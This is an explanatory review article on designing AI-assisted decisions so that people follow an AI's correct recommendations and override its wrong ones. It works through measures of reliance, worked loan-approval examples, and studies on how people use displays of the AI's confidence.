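# Designing AI-assisted decisions so that people rely on the AI appropriately, case by case

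## What does it mean to rely on an AI appropriately in a single case?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors work this way with software that reads scans, and banks with models that score loan applications. Because these systems are often right but sometimes wrong, the person has to judge whether each recommendation is correct.

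Researchers use *appropriate reliance* to mean following an AI's correct recommendations and overriding its wrong ones. A *case* is a single decision, such as whether to approve one loan application. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusal, and the loan officer, who is accountable for the decision, has read the same file and may or may not agree. She relies on the model appropriately if she refuses an applicant who would have defaulted or approves one who would have repaid.

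Some professions write the responsibility into their rules. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a New York court policy that took effect in June 2026. The policy lets lawyers use AI, but where a judge adopts its model rule, a lawyer's signature certifies that she has carefully reviewed any AI-assisted filing and made sure it cites no invented cases. She may face sanctions if she has not.

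Psychologists studied this division of labour long before AI, under the name *judge-advisor system*. An advisor gives an opinion, and a "judge" makes the final decision. In AI research, the AI is the advisor. In the usual experiment, the person answers alone, sees the AI's recommendation, and may then revise their answer. The first answer matters because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a person whose final answer matches the AI's may have relied on it or may have thought the same all along.

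### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review covering autopilots and industrial control systems. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the system. That intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow, but often they don't. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

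Trusting an AI is different from relying on it in a particular case. A loan officer who thinks the model is crude may still follow it on a type of business she has never dealt with, because her own guess would be worse. A colleague who thinks highly of the model may overrule it on an application because he knows that the applicant's employer has just closed. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the everyday example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but can still decide that taking the advice is the best option available.

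In their experiment, too, reliance seems to have changed while trust stayed about the same. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. When people had started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice, they switched 39% of the time with highlighting and 30% without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without.

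In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and concluded that trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. They add that frequent agreement with an AI is no better as evidence of appropriate reliance, since people can agree with it when it is wrong.

### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* is following a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. If a person records her answer to a yes-or-no question before seeing the AI's, we can observe both whenever the two answers disagree. If she was right, she can keep her answer or switch to the AI's, and switching is overreliance. If the AI was right, she can switch or keep her answer, and keeping it is underreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these four outcomes, and its example of an AI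 that gives such advice is a screening tool for dengue fever.

The terms *overreliance* and *underreliance* descend from older ones. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for overreliance on automation and *disuse* for its neglect. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition to be detected is. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Misuse and disuse usually describe how someone treats a whole system, whereas overreliance and underreliance, as used here, are errors on single cases.

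Two tendencies lead people towards one error or the other. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour what an automated system suggests and neglect contrary information, even when that information is correct. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to regard a system's advice as inferior and avoid it. Both are hard to correct because they affect people's decisions across many cases. Loan officers who are told to be more sceptical may well override more of the model's good advice as well as more of its errors.

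A serious objection to defining appropriate reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right is that the definition can count a sensible decision as overreliance. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on applications like this one, and the officer, who has no special knowledge, follows it. If it is wrong this time, she has overrelied by this definition, although any sensible person would have done the same. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition mixes up two difficulties, knowing how good the AI generally is and deciding well with the information at hand. They also found that the definition produces contradictions. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone appears to underrely on the AI, yet researchers who apply the definition to such results often find that most of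 the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which the definition counts as overreliance.

The objection seems right when someone wants to grade a person on one decision. Over many decisions, luck evens out. The outcome-based count remains the usual one because it is easy to make, but it does not show why people went wrong.

### How likely is each side to be right?

When making a decision, the officer needs to know how likely the AI is to be right on the case at hand. This probability is the AI's *correctness likelihood*, and the officer has one too. Neither is directly visible. The AI's confidence score is the closest available estimate of its correctness likelihood, provided the score is *calibrated*, so that, for example, the AI is right in about 80% of the cases it marks 80%.

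Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who Should I Trust* that designers had usually considered only how likely the AI is to be right, when they should compare that with how likely the person is to be right. Suppose an interface warns people not to rely on the model whenever its confidence falls below 70%. On one application the model's confidence is 60%, but the officer is right only 55% of the time on similar files, so the warning steers her towards her own less accurate judgement. On another, the model's confidence is 85%, but she is right 95% of the time because she has handled such businesses for years. The interface gives no warning, even though she would do better to trust herself. People can't easily make this comparison unaided either, because their confidence in themselves is a poor guide to how likely they are to be right.

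If the person and the AI are stronger on different cases, and the person can tell which of them to trust on each case, they can be more accurate together than either is alone. This is *complementary performance*. A person who follows every recommendation cannot achieve it, because the team's accuracy is then the same as the AI's. It is also hard to achieve in practice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which humans with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

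Complementary performance also requires that the AI's errors have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person might learn to spot, from random ones, which nobody can. A model that misreads the income of self-employed applicants makes systematic errors, and an officer who knows this can check those files more closely. If all the errors were random, judging case by case would not help, and the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average and never follow it if it is worse. They note that earlier researchers considered constant reliance appropriate when an automated system is right 99% of the time and a human is right half the time.

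### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define *calibration* as the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability *overtrust*, and trust that falls short of it *distrust*.

*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with the AI's capability. If the loan model is right on 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, but an officer trusts it almost equally for both groups, her trust has poor resolution.

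*Specificity* is the degree to which a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts some functions more than others. A lawyer, for example, might readily accept a tool's summaries but check each citation. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust adjusts from moment to moment, for instance when the situation shifts to one the system handles badly.

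*System-level calibration* means that overall trust matches how good the AI is on average. *Case-level calibration* means that reliance rises and falls with the AI's chance of being right on the case at hand, which requires good resolution and specificity down to the single recommendation. A person can have system-level calibration without case-level calibration. Williams cites tests in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer who knew the exact rate for her own tool would be well calibrated about the tool overall but still not know which of its answers were bad. Similarly, Lee and See report that research on trust between people found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific person.

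Two imaginary loan officers, Anna and Ben, show how much the levels can differ. Each reviews the same 100 applications with a model that is right on 80 of them. Both know that it is right 80% of the time, and each follows it on 80 applications and overrides it on 20. Because the only options are to approve or refuse, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer. Anna has a fair sense of when the model is wrong, but Ben has none, so his 20 overrides fall on right and wrong recommendations in proportion to their numbers.

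| | Correct recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Correct recommendations overridden | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 90 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

Anna and Ben would give the same answers on a questionnaire about the model's accuracy, and both would be perfectly calibrated. Yet Anna gets ten more decisions right than the model, while Ben gets twelve fewer and would have done better to follow it every time without reading the files. Guo and colleagues call Ben's kind of loss *discrimination loss*, the performance lost by following the AI on the wrong cases. They distinguish it from *reliance loss*, the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom.

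The same distinction applies to an AI's confidence scores. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help people decide which recommendations to rely on. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the opposite example, a model that reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. Those scores are badly calibrated but separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), engineers can often fix calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but making the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones typically requires changing the model or its training.

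In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed an AI's advice more often without becoming better at telling when it was right. The 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that drew on both photographs and specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw what the AI concluded from each source. Seeing the two sources agree made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing them disagree had no effect. The researchers had deliberately designed the cases so that agreement was unrelated to correctness, so nobody could have used it to catch errors, but people still treated it as evidence that the AI was right.

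### Three outcomes a designer can aim for

A designer of an AI-assisted decision system usually cares about appropriate reliance, team performance (how accurate the final decisions are) and user experience (how much effort the decisions take, how much people like the system and how confident they feel). These goals don't necessarily improve together.

A team can perform well even if the person never distinguishes the AI's correct advice from its wrong advice. An officer who follows a 95%-accurate model on every file gets 95% of her decisions right but catches none of the model's errors. Reliance can also improve without a clear gain in performance. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting made people readier to take correct advice and did not significantly change how often they resisted wrong advice, yet their final accuracy of 56% was not significantly above the 54% they had managed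 alone.

User experience and appropriate reliance also don't always improve together. In an experiment with 293 people, Ma and colleagues tested three ways of using an estimate of whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right. All three improved both reliance and team performance, but most ratings of the experience did not differ between conditions. Interfaces that make people think before they accept a recommendation, a technique called *cognitive forcing*, have reduced overreliance but required more effort. A tool that mostly agrees with its users can get high trust ratings from people who would never notice its mistakes.

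## How can a designer tell whether people relied on the AI appropriately?

Suppose a bank tests two interfaces for its loan model on the same 100 old applications, for which it knows the right answers. Officers decide each one alone, then see the model's recommendation and give a final answer. The officers' first answer and the model's recommendation are both right on 58 applications. Only the officers are right on 12, only the model is right on 22, and neither is right on 8. The officers alone would get 70 right, and the model alone would get 80.

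Because the only options are to approve or refuse, the officers and the model disagree whenever only one of them is right. This happens on 34 applications, of which the officers got 12 right and the model got 22 right. If officers keep their answer whenever the model agrees with it, an interface can affect only these 34 decisions. With interface A, officers switch to the model's answer on 18 of the 22 applications it got right and keep their own on 3 of the 12 they got right. With interface B, they switch on 14 of the 22 and keep their own on 9 of the 12. The table adds three imaginary strategies for comparison.

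| | Switched when the model was right (of 22) | Kept own answer when the officer was right (of 12) | Agreement rate | Switching rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 18 | 3 | 93% | 79% | 79 |
| Interface B | 14 | 9 | 83% | 50% | 81 |
| Tossing a coin at each disagreement | 11 | 6 | 83% | 50% | 75 |
| Always following the model | 22 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Perfect selection | 22 | 12 | 88% | 65% | 92 |

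### Why the usual measures are not enough

The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The *switching rate* is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight report the agreement rate and eight report the switching rate. Neither rate depends on whether the AI's recommendation was correct. For example, interface B and the coin toss have the same agreement and switching rates, but officers using B get six more applications right. Higher rates aren't better, either. Officers who always picked the right answer would agree with the model 88% of the time, less than the 100% they would score on both rates by always following it.

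Final accuracy is the most common measure in the review, used in 16 studies. It depends on the right answers, but A and B differ by only two applications, so a designer who looked only at accuracy might call them equally good. Officers give up 9 of their 12 correct answers with A and only 3 with B, but they reject 4 correct recommendations with A and 8 with B. Officers therefore need help noticing bad advice when they use A and accepting good advice when they use B.

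Trust ratings are limited in a different way, because a questionnaire produces one number for the whole system, whereas reliance should vary from case to case. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its correct advice but less likely to keep their own correct answers. Both effects were small, but since one improves decisions and the other harms them, a rise in trust could make decisions better or worse.

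### Eight combinations

The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling them. Ten studies take the *traditional view*, which compares the advice with the final answer and ignores the first answer. Another ten take Schemmer and colleagues' *appropriateness view*, which covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Two take the *dominance view*, which comes from 2023 work by Cabitza and colleagues and concerns whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

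| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | left out | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | left out | beneficial underreliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial overreliance |
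| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | left out | detrimental underreliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | left out | beneficial reliance |

The views differ most when the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong. Under the traditional view this is overreliance, even though the person would have made the same mistake without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues object that it matters, especially ethically, whether an AI persuaded someone to drop a right answer or the person could not have solved the case anyway.

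In the dominance view, *overreliance* has an unusual meaning, which is that the AI changed the person's mind. Someone who abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one therefore shows "beneficial overreliance". Under the other two views, the same behaviour is simply correct.

These differences can make published figures impossible to compare. For interface A, the traditional view counts 17 of the model's 20 wrong recommendations as followed, the 8 that matched the officers' own mistakes and 9 others, so the overreliance rate is 85%. Counting only the 12 cases where officers started with the right answer gives 9 out of 12, or 75%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 9 cases by all 34 disagreements, which gives 26%. Anyone who reads that an interface halved overreliance needs to know what the researchers divided by.

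### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

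Interface A has an RAIR of 18/22 (82%) and an RSR of 3/12 (25%). Interface B has an RAIR of 14/22 (64%) and an RSR of 9/12 (75%). The ratios leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. If the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or their own first judgement, and if they change it, they have followed neither.

A designer needs both ratios, because officers who always follow the model have a perfect RAIR but an RSR of zero, and officers who never follow it have the reverse. Five studies in the review instead report a single figure, accuracy on the cases of disagreement. In the loan test, this accuracy is 62% for A, 68% for B and 65% for always following the model, which doesn't show the difference in reliance that the two ratios do.

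Both ratios could reach 100% in theory, but Schemmer and colleagues expect that they rarely will in practice, because nobody can detect random errors. They propose that reliance is appropriate once the team achieves complementary performance, which requires it to beat the AI working alone. To do that, people must keep their own right answers against wrong recommendations more often than they reject right recommendations. With B, officers keep 9 right answers and reject 8 right recommendations, so they beat the AI by one application. With A, they keep 3 and reject 4, so they do worse than the AI by one. But a margin of one in 100 could easily be luck, and the designer learns more from the two ratios than from whether the team beat the AI.

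RSR is also hard to estimate for an accurate system, because it depends on cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate but selected the reviews so that each participant saw eight correct and eight wrong recommendations. Participants alone were right only a little over half the time, so each person's RSR still rested on roughly four reviews. Selecting reviews this way provides enough errors to study, but people may behave differently when half the recommendations are wrong than when errors are rare.

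### Better accuracy without better judgement

Designers often don't have people's first answers, only the AI's recommendations, the final decisions and the right answers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues work out what designers can learn from this information when people see the recommendation from the start (*AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, 2025).

Suppose people can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so they follow both equally often. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, so their expected accuracy is:

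accuracy = (share followed × AI's accuracy) + (share overridden × AI's error rate)

If the AI is right more than half the time, people's accuracy rises as they follow more of its recommendations, even if they choose which ones at random. With a model that is 80% accurate, people who follow a random 70% of its recommendations get 62% of decisions right, and people who follow a random 90% get 74%. A more persuasive layout that moved people from 70% to 90% would raise accuracy by 12 percentage points without helping anyone spot an error. People who choose at random can never do better than the AI, and they match it only if they follow every recommendation.

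While people are still less accurate than the AI, a rise in their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. The designer also has to look at how often people followed the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and people follow it in 7. Their accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which three recommendations they override.

Schoeffer and colleagues turn this range into a score for the quality of reliance. The score runs from 0, the worst people could have done given how often they followed the AI, to 1, the best they could have done. Anna and Ben, the imaginary loan officers in the previous section, each followed 80 of 100 recommendations from an 80%-accurate model, so each could have got from 60 to 100 decisions right. Anna got 90 right, which scores 0.75, and Ben got 68, which scores 0.2. Ben was choosing at random, so in this example a score of 0.2,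 rather than 0, means no ability to tell good recommendations from bad.

The same calculation shows when people follow the AI too rarely to improve on its accuracy. Someone who follows fewer than 60% of an 80%-accurate model's recommendations cannot beat the model, because even if they override every wrong recommendation, they also override too many correct ones.

### The problem of hindsight

All these measures are based on how decisions turned out, so sensibly following advice that was 80% likely to be right counts as overreliance if the advice proves wrong.

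In the loan test, the best policy can get the lowest possible RSR, because RSR is calculated with hindsight. Suppose nothing in the files distinguishes the 12 disagreements where the officers are right from the 22 where the model is right. The officers' best policy is then to follow the model every time, which gives 80 right decisions but an RSR of zero. A designer who saw that figure might try to make the officers more sceptical, which would make their decisions less accurate.

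In 2023 Fok and Weld named the usual approach *outcome-graded* reliance. They argued for *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better, regardless of the outcome. Guo and colleagues developed this idea into a way to measure reliance using statistical decision theory.

They imagine a rational decision-maker who must choose, in each case, between the person's own answer and the AI's. If she knows only how accurate the person and the AI are on average, she always picks the answer of the more accurate one, and her expected score is the *baseline*. If she also sees the case and both answers, and draws the right conclusions from them, her expected score is the *benchmark*. Nobody who chooses between the same two answers with the same information can expect to do better.

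In the loan test, the baseline is 80, the score for always following the model. The benchmark depends on the information in the files. Suppose the only useful clue is whether the applicant is self-employed. Of the 34 disagreements, 14 concern self-employed applicants, and the officers are right on 9 of these. The model is right on 17 of the other 20. The rational decision-maker therefore keeps the officers' answer for self-employed applicants and follows the model for everyone else, which gets 58 + 9 + 17 = 84 right. She cannot expect to reach the 92 of perfect selection, because the files contain nothing that identifies the 8 exceptions to her rule. Her RAIR is 77% and her RSR is 75%, and no one with the same evidence should expect to improve on that combination.

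### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer. The appropriate level is the rational decision-maker's, which in the loan test is 20 out of 34, or 59%. By this standard, officers overrely on the model with interface A, following it in 79% of disagreements, and underrely on it with interface B, following it in 50%. Overreliance and underreliance here describe a rate over many cases, not an error in a single one.

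To measure reliance loss and discrimination loss separately, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the rational decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did. Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and this restricted score, and discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted score and the real people's score.

With interface A, she would have to follow the model in 27 disagreements: all 20 with ordinary applicants and 7 of the 14 with self-employed ones. On average she would get 82 applications right. The officers got 79, so they lost 3 decisions by following the model in the wrong cases, on top of the 2 they lost by following it too often. With interface B, she could follow the model in only 17 disagreements and would again get about 82 right. Officers using B lost about 2 decisions by following the model too seldom and about 1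 by choosing the wrong cases. The two interfaces have almost the same reliance loss, for opposite reasons, and B is better because its users are better at choosing when to follow the model.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 4 decisions here, so that researchers can compare experiments. They also measure performance in payoffs, which may be money or points, so a mistake counts more when it reduces the payoff more. Choosing the wrong side counts little when both sides had nearly the same chance of being right.

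The benchmark is difficult to estimate from real data. If every application is different, you can't tell from the records how often the model would be right on identical applications. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. The upper one treats the observed outcomes as if they were certain in advance, which in the loan test would again give the unattainable 92. For the lower one, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group. Their main results use the upper estimate, so the losses they report may include some unavoidable mistakes. They say their conclusions also held with the lower estimate.

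### What the method revealed about published experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments, including one from 2019 in which Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan found that people became more accurate and accepted more recommendations as the AI provided more information. The reanalysis showed that people in almost every condition would have done better by always following the AI. The benchmark was barely higher than the AI's own accuracy, so people's judgements could add little and no interface could have produced much complementary performance. A designer can make the same check before testing an interface by comparing people's unaided answers with the AI's.

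The reanalysis also showed why telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its verdict. Both conditions had a similar reliance loss, but people who knew the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.

In a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, so that neither would be far better than the other. On multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, people with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results significantly further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions,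 and people achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. If that is right, making people more cautious in general would have helped little, and they needed better ways to tell which of the AI's answers were good.

The split is not a full diagnosis. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other, and that people may discriminate badly because they misjudge the AI's chance of being right or their own. Their method also assumes that the person adopts one of two answers, which doesn't fit tasks such as estimating a price, where people often settle on a number between the two.

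### What asking for a first answer changes

RAIR and RSR require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected such an answer in at least part of their work. Guo and colleagues also assume that people make their own prediction first. But someone who has just worked through a case and committed to an answer may treat advice differently from someone who sees it immediately.

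Schemmer and colleagues accept this as a limitation of their experiment. Deciding first may reduce overreliance, but it may also anchor people to their first answer, so that they give good advice too little weight. They suggest this anchoring could explain why participants so rarely switched to correct advice. They therefore regard their measurements as an approximation of how people really behave.

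Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis covers a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought the rate at which they followed the AI closer to the ideal without helping them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

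RAIR and RSR therefore describe people who have already committed to an answer of their own. If the finished product will show its recommendation straight away, a test that asks people to answer first will probably overstate how independent the product's users will be.

Researchers have proposed ways to get people's unaided answers without asking for them just before each recommendation. In an example from Guo and colleagues, people complete 20 cases alone and then repeat the same 20 with the AI. This leaves some time between the first answer and the advice, although people may remember their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on unaided decisions to predict what a person would have answered, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

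Schoeffer and colleagues do not collect first answers, partly because in many real decisions people never answer without the AI. Their measures work with the interface that people will use, but cannot distinguish someone whom the AI persuaded from someone who already agreed with it. A designer whose product shows recommendations immediately could use these measures in the product and run a separate test with first answers to find out whether people more often err by relying on the AI too much or too little.

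## Does showing the AI's confidence help people judge a single recommendation?

A loan officer needs to know how likely the model is to be right about the application in front of her, so a calibrated confidence score is the obvious thing to show her. She can then check applications marked 60% more carefully than those marked 95%.

But, as Ma and colleagues pointed out, the model's score doesn't measure how likely she is to be right. She also can't use it to tell which of the model's confident recommendations are wrong. Of 200 applications marked 95%, about ten have a wrong recommendation, with the same score as the other 190. She can find those ten only by noticing something the score doesn't reflect, such as a detail in the file.

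Language models make many such errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time (chance would be 50%). In one of the paper's examples, discarding enough of a model's least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also discard more than half of its right answers.

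### People use the score but may not decide better

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early test of confidence scores. Seventy-two people predicted from census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. In each case they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI's. Half the participants also saw a message that the AI was "correct N times out of 10" on similar people.

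People who saw the AI's confidence scores relied on the AI more when its confidence was higher, while people who didn't see the scores followed it about equally at every confidence level. Compared with those who didn't see the scores, people who did chose the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it.

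Yet showing the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of final decisions. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases the AI was unsure about were also hard for people, so people did no better when they relied on their own judgement. When the AI was confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so there were few decisions for them to change.

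The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative attribute, from the AI and telling them that it lacked this information. This made little difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without marital status. Each of the eight groups had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

### Percentages and frequencies

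Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared different ways of displaying confidence. They showed 50 people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis 15 images of skin lesions, of which three were melanomas (a type of skin cancer) and 12 were harmless moles. Participants gave a first answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's verdict, and gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images. Each participant saw one of four displays:

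- No confidence information.
- A raw probability, which was the model's unadjusted output, such as 82.
- A calibrated probability, which was the same output rescaled to match how often the model was right, such as 72.
- A calibrated frequency, which stated that of 100 similar samples the AI would call 72 benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

People who saw the model's confidence as a frequency were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the model was more confident, but confidence had no detectable effect on switching for people who saw either percentage format. People didn't say they understood the frequency any better, so asking users which format is clearest might not have identified the one that changed their behaviour.

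But none of the displays reduced overreliance. The table covers the cases where people were first right and the AI was wrong.

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw probability | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated probability | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences between the four displays are not statistically significant. Across all four, people switched to the AI's answer in 46 of the 86 cases (53%) where they were first right and the AI was wrong, and in 154 of the 289 cases (53%) where they were first wrong and the AI was right. They were no more likely to accept good advice than bad. Their final accuracy was 67%, compared with 53% alone and 80% for the AI.

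The AI's mistakes show why showing its confidence didn't help. It called one melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had first recognised it as cancer. It called a harmless mole cancer with a confidence of 82%, although 74% of participants had first judged it harmless. In both cases, the more people trusted the AI's confidence, the more likely they were to abandon a right answer.

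People's first answers also affected how they used the advice. They called 59% of the images cancer, although only 20% were, probably because missing a cancer seemed worse than raising a false alarm. They were less likely to switch from "cancer" than from "benign", and less likely to switch if they were confident in their first answer. When the AI agreed with them, they changed their answer in only 6 of 375 cases, so a low confidence score is unlikely to correct a mistake that the person and the AI share.

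The frequency display did help in one way when both the person and the AI were wrong. Without confidence information, people who agreed with the AI's wrong answer became about 13 points more confident, on a scale of 0 to 100. With the frequency display, their confidence fell by 2.5 points. In a real clinic, a less confident person might be more willing to ask for a second opinion.

These results don't show that frequencies are better than percentages in general. Only about a dozen participants saw each display, and the frequency message was a long sentence with two numbers, so its wording may have mattered as much as its format.

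*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a more favourable result from an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes. One group of 18 people saw the AI's confidence beside their own, and their accuracy rose significantly while their trust in the AI did not. But participants answered each question three times, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with the confidence levels as well. The AI's answers or the extra attempts may explain some of the improvement.

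### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

In a 2022 experiment, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people sometimes decided better with uncalibrated confidence scores than with calibrated ones. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offers the explanation that a person combines the AI's confidence with her own, and scores that are calibrated on average may not be calibrated for the cases where she is confident or for those where she is doubtful.

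Suppose the loan model states each applicant's chance of repaying, and the officer has already formed a view of her own. The bank later learns what happened to 500 applicants:

| Officer's first view | Model's stated chance of repayment | Applicants | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| Doubtful | 60% | 100 | 80 |
| Hopeful | 60% | 100 | 40 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 300 applicants it rated 10% likely to repay did so, as did 120 of the 200 it rated 60% likely. The officer's view is informative too, since 40% of the applicants she felt hopeful about repaid, compared with 27.5% of those she doubted.

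If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy for applicants marked 60% is to approve the ones the officer doubts and refuse the ones she feels hopeful about, which gets 410 decisions right. No sensible officer would think of this policy, because among applicants with the same score from the model, she would expect the ones she feels hopeful about to be better risks. The best she can do while acting on that expectation is to approve everyone marked 60%, which gets 390 right.

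Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a person who treats higher confidence as stronger evidence may not make the best possible use of the AI's confidence and their own, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is a reasonable guide. The person can do so if the AI's confidence is *human-aligned*, meaning that the predicted outcome never becomes less likely as the AI's confidence and the person's rise.

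One way to achieve this is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI's scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the score would be 80% for the applicants she doubts and 40% for those she feels hopeful about. She could then approve the first group, refuse the second, and get all 410 decisions right. But the system would need her view as an input before displaying a score, and the bank would need enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

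People seem to weigh their own confidence against the AI's advice. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point increase in a person's confidence before seeing the AI's answer reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. This helps people only if they are more confident when they are more likely to be right.

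Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first checked their theory against an existing dataset of 15,063 predictions from 471 people on four tasks. The AI's confidence was closest to being human-aligned when the task was to recognise cities from photographs, the only task in which people with the AI did better than the AI alone. They advise caution because the tasks also differed in other ways, and they had not compared aligned and misaligned confidence scores on the same task.

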